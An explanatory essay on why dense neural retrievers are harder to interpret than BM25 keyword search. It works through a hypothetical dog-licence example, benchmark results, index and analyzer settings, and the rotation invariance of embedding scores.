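# The opacity of dense neural retrievers compared with keyword search

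## How keyword search and embedding search find passages

Dense neural retrievers rank texts by comparing lists of numbers that a neural network has learned to compute from the texts. They are opaque because they return a similarity score without a reason, so it is hard to tell why one text ranked above another. Keyword search, the older method, ranks texts by the words they share with the query, so a person can recompute the score by hand. The difference matters more than it did when search engines only gave people lists of links, because many systems now pass the top few results to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Someone who reads that answer seldom sees what the search left out and has no easy way to learn why.

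Both methods usually search passages, or chunks, that engineers have cut from longer documents. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give 100 tokens as an example of a chunk's length, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Suppose a town council's search page covers three passages of 100 words each, and a resident types "renew dog licence".

| Passage | Subject | "dog" | "licence" | "renew" | Answers the question? |
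|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | How to renew a dog licence | 2 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| B | The same in other words ("extend the permit for your hound") | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| C | The yearly licence of a software package called Dog | 4 | 4 | 0 ("renews" once) | No |

### Keyword search

A keyword search engine goes through the collection once, before anyone types a query, and builds an inverted index, which lists the passages that contain each word and how often the word appears in each. Here the entry for "dog" is A (2), C (4), the entry for "licence" is A (3), C (4), and the entry for "renew" is A (1). The entries for "hound" and "permit" point to B. When the query arrives, the engine looks up its three words, gathers the passages listed for them and scores only those passages. The standard scoring formula, BM25, adds up one number per query word, based on the word's rarity in the collection, its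 count in the passage and the passage's length. Many engines also strip word endings first, so that "renews" in passage C counts as "renew".

Passage B is on none of the three lists, so its score is zero and the engine never retrieves it, though it would help the resident as much as A. This is the vocabulary mismatch problem, in which the person asking has to guess the words that the writer of the answer chose. Jurafsky and Martin trace it to a 1987 paper by Furnas and colleagues.

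Synonyms can greatly reduce the accuracy of keyword search. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, built a set of 46 short profiles of people and the things they like, with questions of the form "who likes X?". When they replaced the liked things in the profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while the score of Qwen3, an embedding model, fell by 38.9%. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, had a language model write 951 questions about Wikipedia articles and threw out any question that shared four words in a row with the text holding its answer. BM25 put the right chunk first for 36.3% of them. It did so for 22.7% of 4,303 unfiltered questions that real readers had asked about research papers, though that collection was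 also several times larger.

### Turning text into embeddings

A remedy existed in outline by 1990, when Deerwester and colleagues proposed Latent Semantic Indexing. Their idea was to give each text a list of numbers in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and to compare the lists instead of the words. The modern version uses a pretrained language model, such as Google's BERT, as an encoder: a text goes in and an embedding comes out, typically some hundreds to thousands of numbers long. A dense retriever has a dual encoder (also known as a bi-encoder). One encoder embeds the query, another embeds the passage, and neither has access to the other's text. The usual score is the dot product of the two embeddings, which multiplies them number by number and adds up the results:

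score(q, p) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

With good encoders, passage B gets a high score for "renew dog licence" even though the two share no words. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), which introduced the retriever DPR, argued that embedding search could replace keyword search in question answering. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models*, a survey by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022), repeats two of the DPR paper's examples. Asked who the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* is, DPR found a passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron". Asked who plays Thoros of Myr in *Game of Thrones*, it missed the name, but BM25 found it.

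The encoders acquire this behaviour through contrastive training, on questions for which somebody has marked a passage as the right one. A common source is *MS MARCO* (2016), a Microsoft collection of 1,010,916 questions from the logs of the Bing search engine and 8,841,823 passages from web pages. For each question the training program takes the marked passage (the positive) and some other passages (the negatives), scores them all, and computes a loss:

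loss = −ln [ exp(s⁺) / ( exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the score of the positive, and the sum runs over the scores s⁻ of the negatives. The loss approaches zero as the positive's score rises further above the negatives' scores. For example, if passage B is the positive for "renew dog licence" and scores 3, while the negatives are passage C, which scores 5, and a page about parking, which scores 1, the fraction is 0.12 and the loss is 2.14. The program adjusts the weights inside both encoders slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set. If B scores 5 and C scores 3 after training, the fraction is 0.87 and the loss is 0.14.

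What the model learns depends heavily on the negatives. The easiest to get are passages that belong to other questions in the same training batch, but these are mostly off topic and so easy to tell from the right answer. Engineers therefore add hard negatives, often from the top results of a keyword search, which would turn up passages like C. Most MS MARCO questions have only one marked passage, as Zhao and colleagues note, although the collection probably holds others that answer the question. If A is marked, B can end up among the negatives, and training then pushes it away from a question that it answers. The labels also don't record why the marked passage was right.

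After training, the passage encoder embeds every chunk in the collection once and stores the results. Because one embedding represents the whole chunk, adding any text to the chunk changes the embedding. Many systems put the document's title and section headings in front of each chunk before embedding it. Kuehlkamp and colleagues compared real headings with headings taken from unrelated documents. The real headings scored higher on both of their collections, by 0.010 and 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. The placement of chunk boundaries had two to four times as much effect as the headings, but all of these effects were small.

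At query time the retriever embeds the query and looks for the passage embeddings that have the highest dot products with it, a task known as nearest-neighbour search. An inverted index is no help, since there are no words to look up. Comparing the query with every passage in MS MARCO would take about nine billion multiplications if each embedding had 1,024 numbers, so programs such as the open-source library Faiss search approximately. In one common design, the program sorts the stored embeddings into clusters beforehand and compares the query only with embeddings in the nearest clusters. This is fast, but it can miss a high-scoring passage in a cluster it did not search. The retriever then returns the k passages with the highest scores it found, known as the top k. Some passage is always nearest, so unless engineers set a minimum score, a dense retriever returns k results even when the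 collection holds nothing on the subject, whereas a keyword engine returns an empty list if none of the query words appear in the collection.

### Reranking, and the generator

The dual encoder is fast because it embeds the passages ahead of time, but this makes it less accurate. A reranker, or cross-encoder, takes the query and one passage together as a single text and gives the pair one score, so every word of the query can affect how the model processes every word of the passage. Jurafsky and Martin call this the most powerful approach. However, the model can't process any passage until the query arrives, and ranking all of MS MARCO for one query would mean running it 8.8 million times. Engineers therefore use a faster retriever to choose the first 100 or 1,000 candidates and the reranker to reorder only those.

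Weller and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy on their 46 profiles, before the change to synonyms. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model acting as a reranker, all the profiles and all 1,000 questions in one prompt, and it picked the right profiles for every question. The best embedding model placed fewer than 60% of the right profiles in its top two. But a reranker can only reorder the passages it receives, and a keyword retriever would never pass it passage B.

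Hybrid search partly addresses this by running a keyword retriever and a dense retriever side by side and merging their ranked lists. BM25 scores and dot products are on different scales, so adding them makes little sense. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) describes the usual solution, reciprocal rank fusion, which uses only each passage's position in the lists. A passage scores 1/(k + rank) in each list, where k is a constant, and the sum of its scores determines its place in the final order.

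Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) joins a retriever to a language model. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). In the basic form that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the retriever returns the top k passages for a question, and a program puts them into a prompt, followed by the question and an instruction to answer it from those passages. The language model, here called the generator, then writes the answer. Developers build systems this way because a language model on its own sometimes makes up facts, and its training text stops at some date and does not include a company's private files.

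The generator can also cite the passages in its prompt, and a reader can check the answer against them. But it cannot cite passages that ranked too low to enter the prompt. If the council's system passes on only the top-ranked passage, and that passage is C, the generator has only a page about software licences to work from, and its answer will not point to A or B. Kuehlkamp and colleagues write that retrieval "determines which passages such a system ever surfaces", and in most RAG systems the core of the retrieval component is a dense retriever.

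### How the two compare in quality

Researchers compare retrievers on collections in which people have marked the relevant passages for each query. Recall@k is the share of relevant passages that appear in the first k results. MRR@10, or mean reciprocal rank, is one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage (zero if the top ten hold none), averaged over all queries. nDCG@10, or normalised discounted cumulative gain, adds up credit for every relevant passage in the top ten, with less credit at lower ranks, and divides the sum by the total for a perfect ordering. If the council's retriever had returned C, A and B in that order, its recall@2 would be 0.5, its reciprocal rank 0.5 and its nDCG@10 about 0.69.

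MS MARCO serves for testing as well as training, which favours models that learned from it. *BEIR* (2021) set a harder test: 18 datasets from different fields and tasks, on which a retriever has to work without further training. At that time BM25 held up well across the collection, and dense retrievers often fell behind other methods. That has changed. Velev and Spitz (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, ran 33 retrievers without tuning them, on MS MARCO, on the 14 publicly available BEIR datasets and on five other benchmarks. Five of the 33 give the picture:

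| Retriever | Kind | MS MARCO (MRR@10) | BEIR (nDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Keyword | 0.185 | 0.427 |
| DPR | Dense, from 2020 | 0.106 | 0.251 |
| GTE (large v1.5) | Dense | 0.361 | 0.587 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | Dense, built on a large language model | 0.389 | 0.612 |
| SPLADE-v3 | Learned sparse: a neural model that puts weights on vocabulary words | 0.403 | 0.508 |

The best dense models are now well ahead of BM25 on both collections, though DPR is behind it. They are also slower. BM25 took 28 milliseconds per query on average, and NV-Embed-v2 took 159 on BEIR alone. Velev and Spitz left out the newest retrievers, which developers train for queries that require reasoning. The gap is wider on those queries. On BRIGHT, a benchmark where the relevant text may be, for example, another programming problem solved with the same technique, BM25 averages an nDCG@10 of 14.5 out of 100. Three dense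 retrievers trained for such queries score 24.4, 25.5 and 28.9, according to published results collected in *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026).

Average scores hide the cases where keyword search beats embedding search, and some of these cases involve simple questions. Weller and colleagues tested questions as plain as "who likes X?" on a collection they had enlarged to 50,000 profiles. BM25 came close to a perfect score, while the embedding models struggled to reach a recall@100 of 20%.

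Configuration also matters a good deal. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, studied search agents, systems in which a language model writes its own queries and searches repeatedly. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 research questions over 100,195 long documents. Earlier agents running on GPT-5 had answered 58.3% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 73.0% with a dense retriever. Hsu and colleagues adjusted BM25's two parameters for long documents, let each search retrieve up to 1,000 results instead of five, and gave the agent separate tools for browsing results and opening documents. GPT-5 with BM25 then reached 74.6%, and GPT-5.5 reached 83.1%. They did not give a dense retriever the same improvements, so the experiment shows how much poor settings had held BM25 back, but not which method would do better on equal terms.

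Keyword and dense retrievers also tend to fail on different queries. Velev and Spitz took the hardest tenth of the queries for each model and found much less overlap between the two families than among dense models tuned to follow instructions, which supports hybrid search. Choosing the better retriever for each query would take less computation than always running both, but nobody has a reliable way to do it. In the code-search experiments of *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), BM25 strictly beat dense retrieval on 24% of the queries in one set and 21% in another. Choosing perfectly would have added about 0.09 to nDCG@10. The researchers tried classifiers based on the form of the query and on its embedding, then two language models as judges, but none did reliably better than chance at identifying the queries where BM25 would win. The second set had only 132 queries, so the tests may have missed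 a weak signal there.

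## What can be read from a BM25 score

Accuracy is one reason to choose a retriever. Another is that a person may need to find out why it ranked the passages as it did. Five questions, which one can put to any retriever, show how far this is possible:

1. Why did it return this passage?
2. Why did it rank this passage above that one?
3. Why did it leave another passage out?
4. What would change the order?
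5. Would the same query give the same result again?

A ranking is inspectable if a person can find the actual reasons for it, check them and use them to predict what a change would do. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, call an explanation of one document's score pointwise, an explanation of why one document outranks another pairwise, and a single explanation of the whole top k listwise. A patent examiner or a medical reviewer, who may have to show that a search was thorough, also needs to know what it left out and whether a colleague would get the same list.

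### Seeing a calculation and understanding it

Writers use "transparent" and "interpretable" loosely. Here, a calculation is transparent if anyone can inspect it, and interpretable if a person who inspects it can explain the result in ordinary terms. Many dense retrievers are transparent but not interpretable. They are free to download, so anyone can print every number that goes into a score, but the printout would run to millions of multiplications and would not explain the score in ordinary terms.

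Knowing the method in outline may not help much either. In *Can Semantic Search be more interpretable?*, a blog post about search tools for librarians, Tay uses the medical database PubMed as an example. PubMed, whose method is mostly public, finds the articles that match a Boolean query (search words joined by AND, OR and NOT), sorts them with BM25, and reorders the top 500 with a model trained on users' clicks. Tay doubts that knowing this helps a librarian explain the results of a particular search. An older blog post, The Noisy Channel's *Transparency in information retrieval* (2008), argues that searchers want to know why an engine returned something, but most don't care how it computed the result. By that standard, even textbook ranking formulas, "published in all of their gory detail", are opaque to the people who use them.

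When a method is too complicated to follow, researchers can use separate means to explain its decisions afterwards. Such a post-hoc explanation can be plausible without being faithful, meaning that it sounds right but does not give the actual cause of the score. Suppose the town council's search page put this note under passage C: "Shown because this page covers renewing a dog licence." A resident would probably believe it, but C is about software, and the engine ranked it highly because it contains "dog" and "licence" four times each. One can test an explanation by changing what it names. If the software company renamed its product Cat, the page's relevance to dog owners would not change, but its score for "renew dog licence" would fall by almost half.

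### The formula and the sums

Robertson and colleagues published BM25 in the mid-1990s, and engineers have since used many slightly different versions. *Understanding Scanned Receipts* (2020), a paper on matching lines from shop receipts to entries on the web, gives a common form:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × f × (k₁ + 1) / ( f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / avgdl) )

IDF(q) = ln( 1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) )

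The sum runs over the words q of the query Q. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives more weight to words found in fewer passages. N is the number of passages in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. The rest of each term depends on the passage D, in which the word occurs f times. It grows with f but never reaches k₁ + 1, and each repetition adds less than the one before.

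|D| is the passage's length and avgdl is the average length in the collection. A passage may be long because its author is wordy, which calls for a discount on its word counts, or because it covers more ground, which does not. The setting b, between 0 and 1, fixes the size of the discount. The theory behind BM25 supplies no values for k₁ and b. Researchers choose them by experiment, and other people, as Tay, in *Deep dive into AI powered embedding based search*, remarks, tend to keep the standard values.

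Suppose the council's collection holds 1,000 passages with an average length of 100 words. "Dog" occurs in 20 of them, "renew" in 50 and "licence" in 100, and the settings are k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75. All three passages are of average length, so the length part equals 1 and has no effect. The rarity weight of "dog" is ln(1 + 980.5/20.5), or 3.89. Passage A contains the word twice, so the frequency part is 2 × 2.2 / (2 + 1.2) = 1.375. The product of the two, 5.35, is the share of A's score that comes from "dog". The shares for "renew" and "licence" are calculated the same way.

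| | "dog" | "licence" | "renew" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity weight | 3.89 | 2.30 | 2.99 | |
| A (how to renew a dog licence) | 5.35 | 3.61 | 2.99 | 11.95 |
| B (the same in other words) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (software called Dog), with a stemmer | 6.58 | 3.89 | 2.99 | 13.46 |
| C, without a stemmer | 6.58 | 3.89 | 0 | 10.47 |

C ranks first with a stemmer, which strips word endings, and A ranks first without one. In a real collection, a stemmer would also raise the number of passages counted as containing "renew" above 50, but this would lower the 2.99 equally for A and C, so C would still lead by 1.51.

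Each share depends on one query word and one passage, not on the rest of the query, so "dog" gives A 5.35 points whatever else the resident types. *BM25S* (Lù, 2024) describes a program that uses this to make search faster. It computes every word's share for every passage while indexing the collection, then only adds up stored numbers when a query arrives. The same property makes the score readable, because the score is exactly the sum of the words' shares. It also means that BM25 ignores word order and whether "dog" stands next to "licence" or three sentences away.

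### Answering the five questions

With the stemmer on, the engine returned C because it contains all three words, and ranked it above A because two of them occur more often in C. Of C's 1.51-point lead, 1.23 comes from "dog" and 0.28 from "licence". BM25 calculates the score by adding up each word's contribution, so this explanation is faithful to the calculation, and anyone with the counts can check it by hand.

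The search left out B because B contains none of the query words. Every other unscored passage was left out for the same reason, so a person can tell, without seeing those passages, that the search missed everything on the subject that uses only other words. A scored passage can also be left out if the system passes only the top result to a generator. In that case A is missing because its score of 11.95 is lower than 13.46.

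An engineer can also work out the effect of most changes on paper before touching the system. If A used "renew" twice instead of once at the same length, it would score 13.07 and stay second. Using it three times would bring A to 13.65 and first place. If C were twice as long with the same query-word counts, its score would drop to about 11.05. If the resident left "dog" out of the query, C would still lead, by 6.88 to 6.60. Adding "hound" to the query would bring in B.

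A repeated query gets the same BM25 scores on a single unchanged index, but large systems rarely run on one. Elastic's *Getting consistent scoring*, an older documentation page for the widely used search engine Elasticsearch, warns that a user who runs the same request twice may get the results in a different order. Elasticsearch divides an index into parts called shards, can keep several copies of each, and sends queries to the copies in turn. Deleted documents stay in the counts N and n until the engine clears them out, which happens at different times in different copies, so the copies can hold different rarity weights for the same word. Two documents with equal scores may also swap places, because the engine breaks ties by an internal number that can differ between copies. Elastic recommends sending all of one user's queries to the same copies.

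Documents with tied BM25 scores can change order between runs, but the effect on measured ranking quality is usually small. In a test in *Repeatability Corner Cases in Document Ranking* (2018), repeated BM25 runs gave an nDCG@20 of between 0.1405 and 0.1408. Breaking ties in a fixed way removed the variation but made queries 18% slower in one test and 23% slower in another.

### Where the reading gets hard

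Saha and colleagues write that researchers generally regard BM25 as inherently explainable, along with decision trees and rule-based systems, but that which models belong in this class is open to debate. Moshkovitz and colleagues argued in 2020 that even k-means, a simple method for sorting data into groups, can be opaque because it draws its boundaries by combining many features. BM25 also combines features, one for each query word.

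A good explanation of a ranking may not help the person searching much. In the council's search, the reason C ranks first is clear and correct, but C is still the wrong page. BM25 measures how well a passage's words match the query's words, so a person who knows exactly why the match was strong still has to open the passage to find out whether it answers the question. An engineer, however, can use the score to see what kind of mistake this is and so what to try next, such as a filter that keeps software pages out of the results.

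The order of A and C also depended on a setting that does not appear in the formula, the choice of analyzer, which is the component that decides what counts as a word. Elasticsearch uses its standard analyzer unless a developer chooses another, according to Elastic's *Configure text analysis*. Elastic's *Analyzer reference* explains that this analyzer splits text at word boundaries, drops most punctuation, puts everything in lower case and can remove stopwords, which are very common words such as "the". It does not stem, so with the default settings the resident gets A first. A developer might sensibly switch on English stemming so that a search for "dogs" also finds pages that say "dog". C would then move to the top, and the results page would not show the resident that a setting had changed.

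Lowercasing matters just as much in this example, because it makes the product name "Dog" match the animal "dog". An engine that kept capitals would give C no points for that word, so C would score only 6.88 even with the stemmer.

The effect of these choices on a particular collection has to be measured, because it can't be read from the formula alone. On average they seem to make little difference. When Lù tested BM25 on the BEIR datasets, adding a stemmer raised the mean nDCG@10 from 38.4 to 39.7 out of 100. But the score rose from 74.8 to 80.4 on questions from the website Quora and fell from 35.8 to 33.1 on Touché, a collection of arguments. Changing k₁ and b had larger effects. Moving from k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75 to k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4 raised the score on the fact-checking dataset FEVER from 48.1 to 63.8 and lowered it on ArguAna, which asks for counter-arguments, from 49.3 to 40.8.

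The exact version of the formula matters less. Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues (2020), in *Which BM25 Do You Mean?*, compared eight versions on three collections of news articles, with the same text processing throughout, and found no significant differences in quality. They note that more mundane settings, such as the choice of stopwords, often make a larger difference. But the version does affect what a person can make of a particular number:

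- Lucene, the open-source library on which Elasticsearch runs, leaves out the factor (k₁ + 1). It would give A 5.43 and C 6.12, in the same order as before, so a BM25 score means nothing without the formula that produced it.
- The original formula has no added 1 in the rarity weight. The weight is therefore negative for a word that occurs in more than half of the passages, and a passage loses points for containing it.
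- Lucene stores each document's length in a single byte, which allows only 256 different lengths. A person who recomputes a score from the exact length may get a slightly different result from the engine's.

Outsiders cannot always learn which choices went into an engine. Most of the BM25 programs that Lù compared averaged between 39.7 and 40 on BEIR with similar settings, but Elasticsearch reached 42.0. Lù attributed the variation to how the programs split text into words, and found that Elastic's documentation did not clearly describe this. Commercial vendors can disclose even less. BCS IRSG's *BM25*, a post by the information retrieval group of the British Computer Society, says most search vendors claim to use BM25 but "will never go into details". Many of them also rerank the results with a method of their own, in which case the BM25 sum no longer explains the final order.

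Another difficulty is that the rarity weights depend on every passage in the collection. In the engine without a stemmer, A leads C by 11.95 to 10.47. If the council adds 300 passages of average length about library cards and parking permits, all containing "renew" but neither "dog" nor "licence", then "renew" becomes a common word. Its weight drops from 2.99 to 1.31, and the other two weights rise a little. A now scores 11.04 and C 11.36, so their order has changed although nobody has edited either passage. Someone who looked only at A and C would not find the cause.

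Splitting an index can also change the ranking, because by default each Elasticsearch shard calculates its own term weights. Suppose two shards each hold 500 of the original passages, and "renew" and "licence" occur equally often in both. If A's shard has 18 of the 20 passages that mention "dog" and C's shard has the other two, "dog" weighs 3.30 for A and 5.30 for C. C then outranks A, 12.85 to 11.12, again without a stemmer. Elastic's documentation suggests keeping a small collection in one shard, or using an option that collects the counts from all shards before scoring.

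Long queries also make a BM25 score harder to read. To recompute A's score for three words, a person needs 11 numbers: N, three counts of passages, three counts within A, two lengths and two settings. A query of fifty different words needs 105, and comparing A with one other passage takes 51 more. The sum is still exact and can be inspected, but few people would find a reason for the score in it. Words with low weights can together decide the result. A word that occurs in half of the 1,000 passages weighs only 0.69, but ten such words, each used once, add 6.93 to a passage's score, which is more than "dog" adds to A's. Stopword lists remove only some of these words.

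The questions in the BRIGHT benchmark can run to several sentences. Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*, tried to reproduce its published BM25 results with standard software and got different numbers. They traced the difference to a poorly documented choice by the benchmark's creators, who had applied BM25's weighting to the words of the query as well as to those of the documents. This squares the rarity weights and limits how much a word gains by occurring repeatedly in the query. It raised the average nDCG@10 from 13.7 to 14.8 but lowered the score on some of BRIGHT's datasets. Both methods are called BM25, so a reader who assumed the usual one would have explained the rankings wrongly. The researchers could still isolate the cause because every step was open to inspection.

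### What searchers understand

The public seems to have a rough grasp of keyword matching and little interest in the details. Thomas, von Billerbeck and colleagues, in *Investigating searchers' mental models to inform search explanations*, surveyed more than 400 people about how web search engines rank pages and interviewed 11 others face to face. Participants understood that wording and popularity matter, but some wrongly believed that websites can pay for a higher rank. They knew most about the factors that a results page already shows, for example by highlighting the query's words. This is mildly encouraging for keyword search, because when an engine ranks by words, the highlighted words are part of the real reason for a page's rank.

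The snippets under each result explain only part of its ranking, however. The Noisy Channel points out that they may confirm that a result is relevant, but they do not show what distinguishes it from other documents with the same words. In the council's case, both A and C would appear with "dog" and "licence" highlighted, and the resident would have no sign that C owed its position to the number of repetitions.

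In *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations*, Juneja, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied whether people want explanations. They asked 86 people how search engines choose results, planning to exclude anyone who mentioned technical ideas such as tf-idf, a word-counting method closely related to BM25, but nobody did. They then interviewed 12 people without a technical background. None had known that Google offers an explanation beside each result, and many found it too obvious or too broad to be useful. One said it did not help to learn that a result suited searchers in the United States. The interviewees saw no need for explanations when they wanted a single fact, but wanted them for medical questions and other decisions with consequences. They asked for short explanations that would help them act, such as advice on which word to add to the query or remove from it.

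That last request is similar to asking what would change the order, which can be worked out from BM25's sums. But both studies concern web search, which uses many signals besides words, and neither tested whether people can follow a BM25 sum. Tay thinks they can "with some study", because people can see that a passage scores higher when it repeats a query word and when that word is rare. Predicting an order is harder because it also requires the counts.

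Many professional searchers don't consider BM25 readable enough. They prefer Boolean queries, which sort documents into those that match and those that don't. For the council's collection, a librarian might write (dog OR hound) AND (licence OR permit) AND (renew OR renews OR extend). This retrieves A, B and C, and it is clear why each one matched. Adding NOT software would remove C, along with any other page about dog licences that mentions software. BM25 doesn't offer this control. Without the stemmer, it returned C even though C lacked one of the three words, and, as Tay notes, it does not guarantee that the top results contain every word in the query.

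Patent searchers have to show what they looked for, because the result can decide whether an invention gets a patent. *Teaching Language Models to Narrow Boolean Patent Searches from Search Feedback* (2026) calls the ability to audit a search "a requirement rather than a preference" and describes neural retrievers as hard to audit document by document. Its dataset contains 38,397 search reports from the Japan Patent Office, with 425,405 lines of Boolean queries, or about 11 per report. Anyone can run those lines again and see how many documents each one matches.

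All 14 trained librarians in the laboratory study *Think outside the search box* (2022) felt secure or very secure in using Boolean operators, and 8 of them used AND every day. But Boolean queries become hard to read as they grow. According to *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026), a query for a systematic review, which tries to find all the studies on a medical question, commonly has dozens of clauses, and even experienced specialists can find it difficult to write a good one. *Search Strategy Formulation for Systematic Reviews* (2021) argues that the complexity of these queries causes a lack of transparency. They are prone to error, and searchers have to rewrite them for each database because the syntax differs, which makes the results harder to reproduce. The same work reports Hjørland's 2015 argument that exact matching still gives an expert far more control than any ranking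 formula. Reviewers in medicine, law and patents still rely on Boolean queries.

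## Why a dense similarity score does not state its reasons

The answers to the five questions are much less informative for a dense retriever. Suppose the council replaces BM25 with one, and the query "renew dog licence" scores 0.84 with passage A, 0.81 with B and 0.62 with C. This ranking is better than BM25's because the two useful pages now come first. But the only available explanation for A ranking first is that 0.84 is more than 0.81. If the system left out another useful page, either that page scored lower or the search program never looked at it. To learn what would change the order, an engineer has to edit a passage, embed it again and check the new score. This is quick, but unlike with BM25, nobody can work out the result beforehand. Only the question about repeating a search has an answer comparable to BM25's, because an unchanged model searching an unchanged index will normally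 return the same list.

*IMRNNs* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2026) contrasts BM25's transparent term matching with dense retrievers, which it calls black boxes because users cannot tell which aspects of a query influenced the result. However, the arithmetic behind a dense score is easy to see and is similar to BM25's.

### A sum without names

Many dense retrievers use the cosine similarity of the two embeddings as the score:

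cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (|q| × |d|)

|q| is the length of the query's embedding, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and |d| is the same for the passage. Many models scale their embeddings to length 1, which makes the cosine equal to the dot product. This score is therefore also a sum, with one product for each dimension (each position in the list of numbers). The retrievers that Wu, Zhang and Nie (2026) tested in *Learning to Select* have between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions, so a complete breakdown of passage A's 0.84 would list at least 1,024 products. Unlike the shares of a BM25 score, which each belong to a word, each of these products belongs only to a numbered dimension.

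One might hope to learn what dimension 17 stands for by studying many passages. The difficulty is that the same scores can come from completely different dimensions. An orthogonal matrix R is one that satisfies RᵀR = I, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector as it is. Multiplying by R rotates or mirrors the whole space without changing any length or angle. If a developer applies the same R to the query and the passage, the score does not change:

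(Rq) · (Rd) = qᵀRᵀRd = qᵀd = q · d

The lengths |q| and |d| stay the same too, since |q|² is q · q, so the proof holds for the cosine as well, as *Exploiting Distribution Constraints for Scalable and Efficient Image Retrieval* (2024) shows in a few lines. Two embeddings of two numbers each are enough to see the effect:

| Axes | Query | Passage | First product | Second product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
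| Original | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | (−0.14, 0.99) | (0.14, 0.99) | −0.02 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

On the original axes, the two dimensions contribute equally. On the rotated ones, nearly the whole score comes from the second dimension, and the first lowers it slightly. Both breakdowns are correct. If a developer added the same rotation as the last step of both encoders, every ranking would stay the same, but the products in each breakdown would change. Saying that a passage ranked first "because of dimension 2" would therefore describe the choice of axes.

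Engineers rotate embeddings in practice. For example, in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026) apply a random rotation before rounding embeddings to save storage, because it spreads the variation more evenly across the embedding's dimensions without changing the dot products.

One can also write BM25's score as a dot product, with one dimension per vocabulary word, and rotating that space would change the shares without changing the totals. But unlike the axes of a dense embedding, BM25's axes have a meaning before anyone computes a score. Passage A's number on the "dog" axis comes from its count of "dog", so replacing that word with another of the same length removes the 5.35 points and does not change the shares of "licence" and "renew". In a dense embedding, changing one word of the text generally changes all the numbers.

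Some rotations of the axes are easier to interpret than others. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) compares "ultraviolet" and "light" using GloVe, an older set of 300-dimensional embeddings for single words. The cosine is 0.485 on two sets of axes that differ by a rotation. On one set, many small products add up to the total. On the other, a single axis contributes 0.296, and the researchers labelled it "spectrum" after looking at the words with the highest values on it. They found the readable axes by making the values on different axes as statistically independent as possible. Because the score is the same on both sets, the reasons have to come from an additional method like this one, and researchers have since developed several for dense retrievers.

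### The objection that training favours some axes

The rotation argument shows that the score does not single out any axes, and theory suggests that training should not either. The contrastive loss depends only on scores, so it is the same for a model and its rotated copy. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) notes that ordinary gradient descent from the usual random starting weights is also unaffected by a fixed rotation.

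In practice, language models do favour some axes. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined this effect in the list of numbers that a language model's layers pass to one another, and tentatively attributed it to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each dimension. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, since the effect disappeared when a small model was trained with plain gradient descent instead. Dense retrievers are built from language models, so they may inherit some of it.

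The individual dimensions of language models seem to match across models slightly better than random directions do. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared 12 language models' responses to 627 sentences. They matched each dimension of one model with the most similar single dimension of another, then checked on other sentences how closely the two moved together. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The models' own axes did better in all 12 comparisons, but they fell far short of the best rotation the researchers could find. They also matched simple properties of language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, a little better than random axes did.

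A dimension can also contribute heavily to a score without explaining the ranking. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that in two layers of the language model XLNet, one dimension supplied more than 99% of the cosine expected between two random words, because its value was far from zero for almost every word. Such a dimension adds about the same amount to the scores of passages A, B and C, so it explains why all three are high but almost nothing about their order. The problem is less common in retrievers. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) examined 19 models and found nine, mostly plain language models, in which a single dimension held more than 1% of the variation. Most of the models trained for comparing texts spread the variation more evenly, with E5-Mistral as an exception.

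Some developers deliberately train a model to put the most useful information in the first numbers of its embedding. In this method, called Matryoshka training, they compute the loss on the whole embedding and also on shorter versions that keep only, say, the first 64 or 256 numbers. On a code-search benchmark, *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) reports that the first 256 of 768 numbers kept 99.9% of the full embedding's nDCG@10. In *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026), the early numbers of three such models grouped Wikipedia and research articles by category better than the same quantity of late or randomly chosen numbers.

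This fixes the order of the dimensions only roughly. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er, 2026) shows that if training uses only a few lengths, the dimensions between one length and the next can still be rotated among themselves without changing the loss. Training on every length removes this freedom, but the proof covers only simple linear models.

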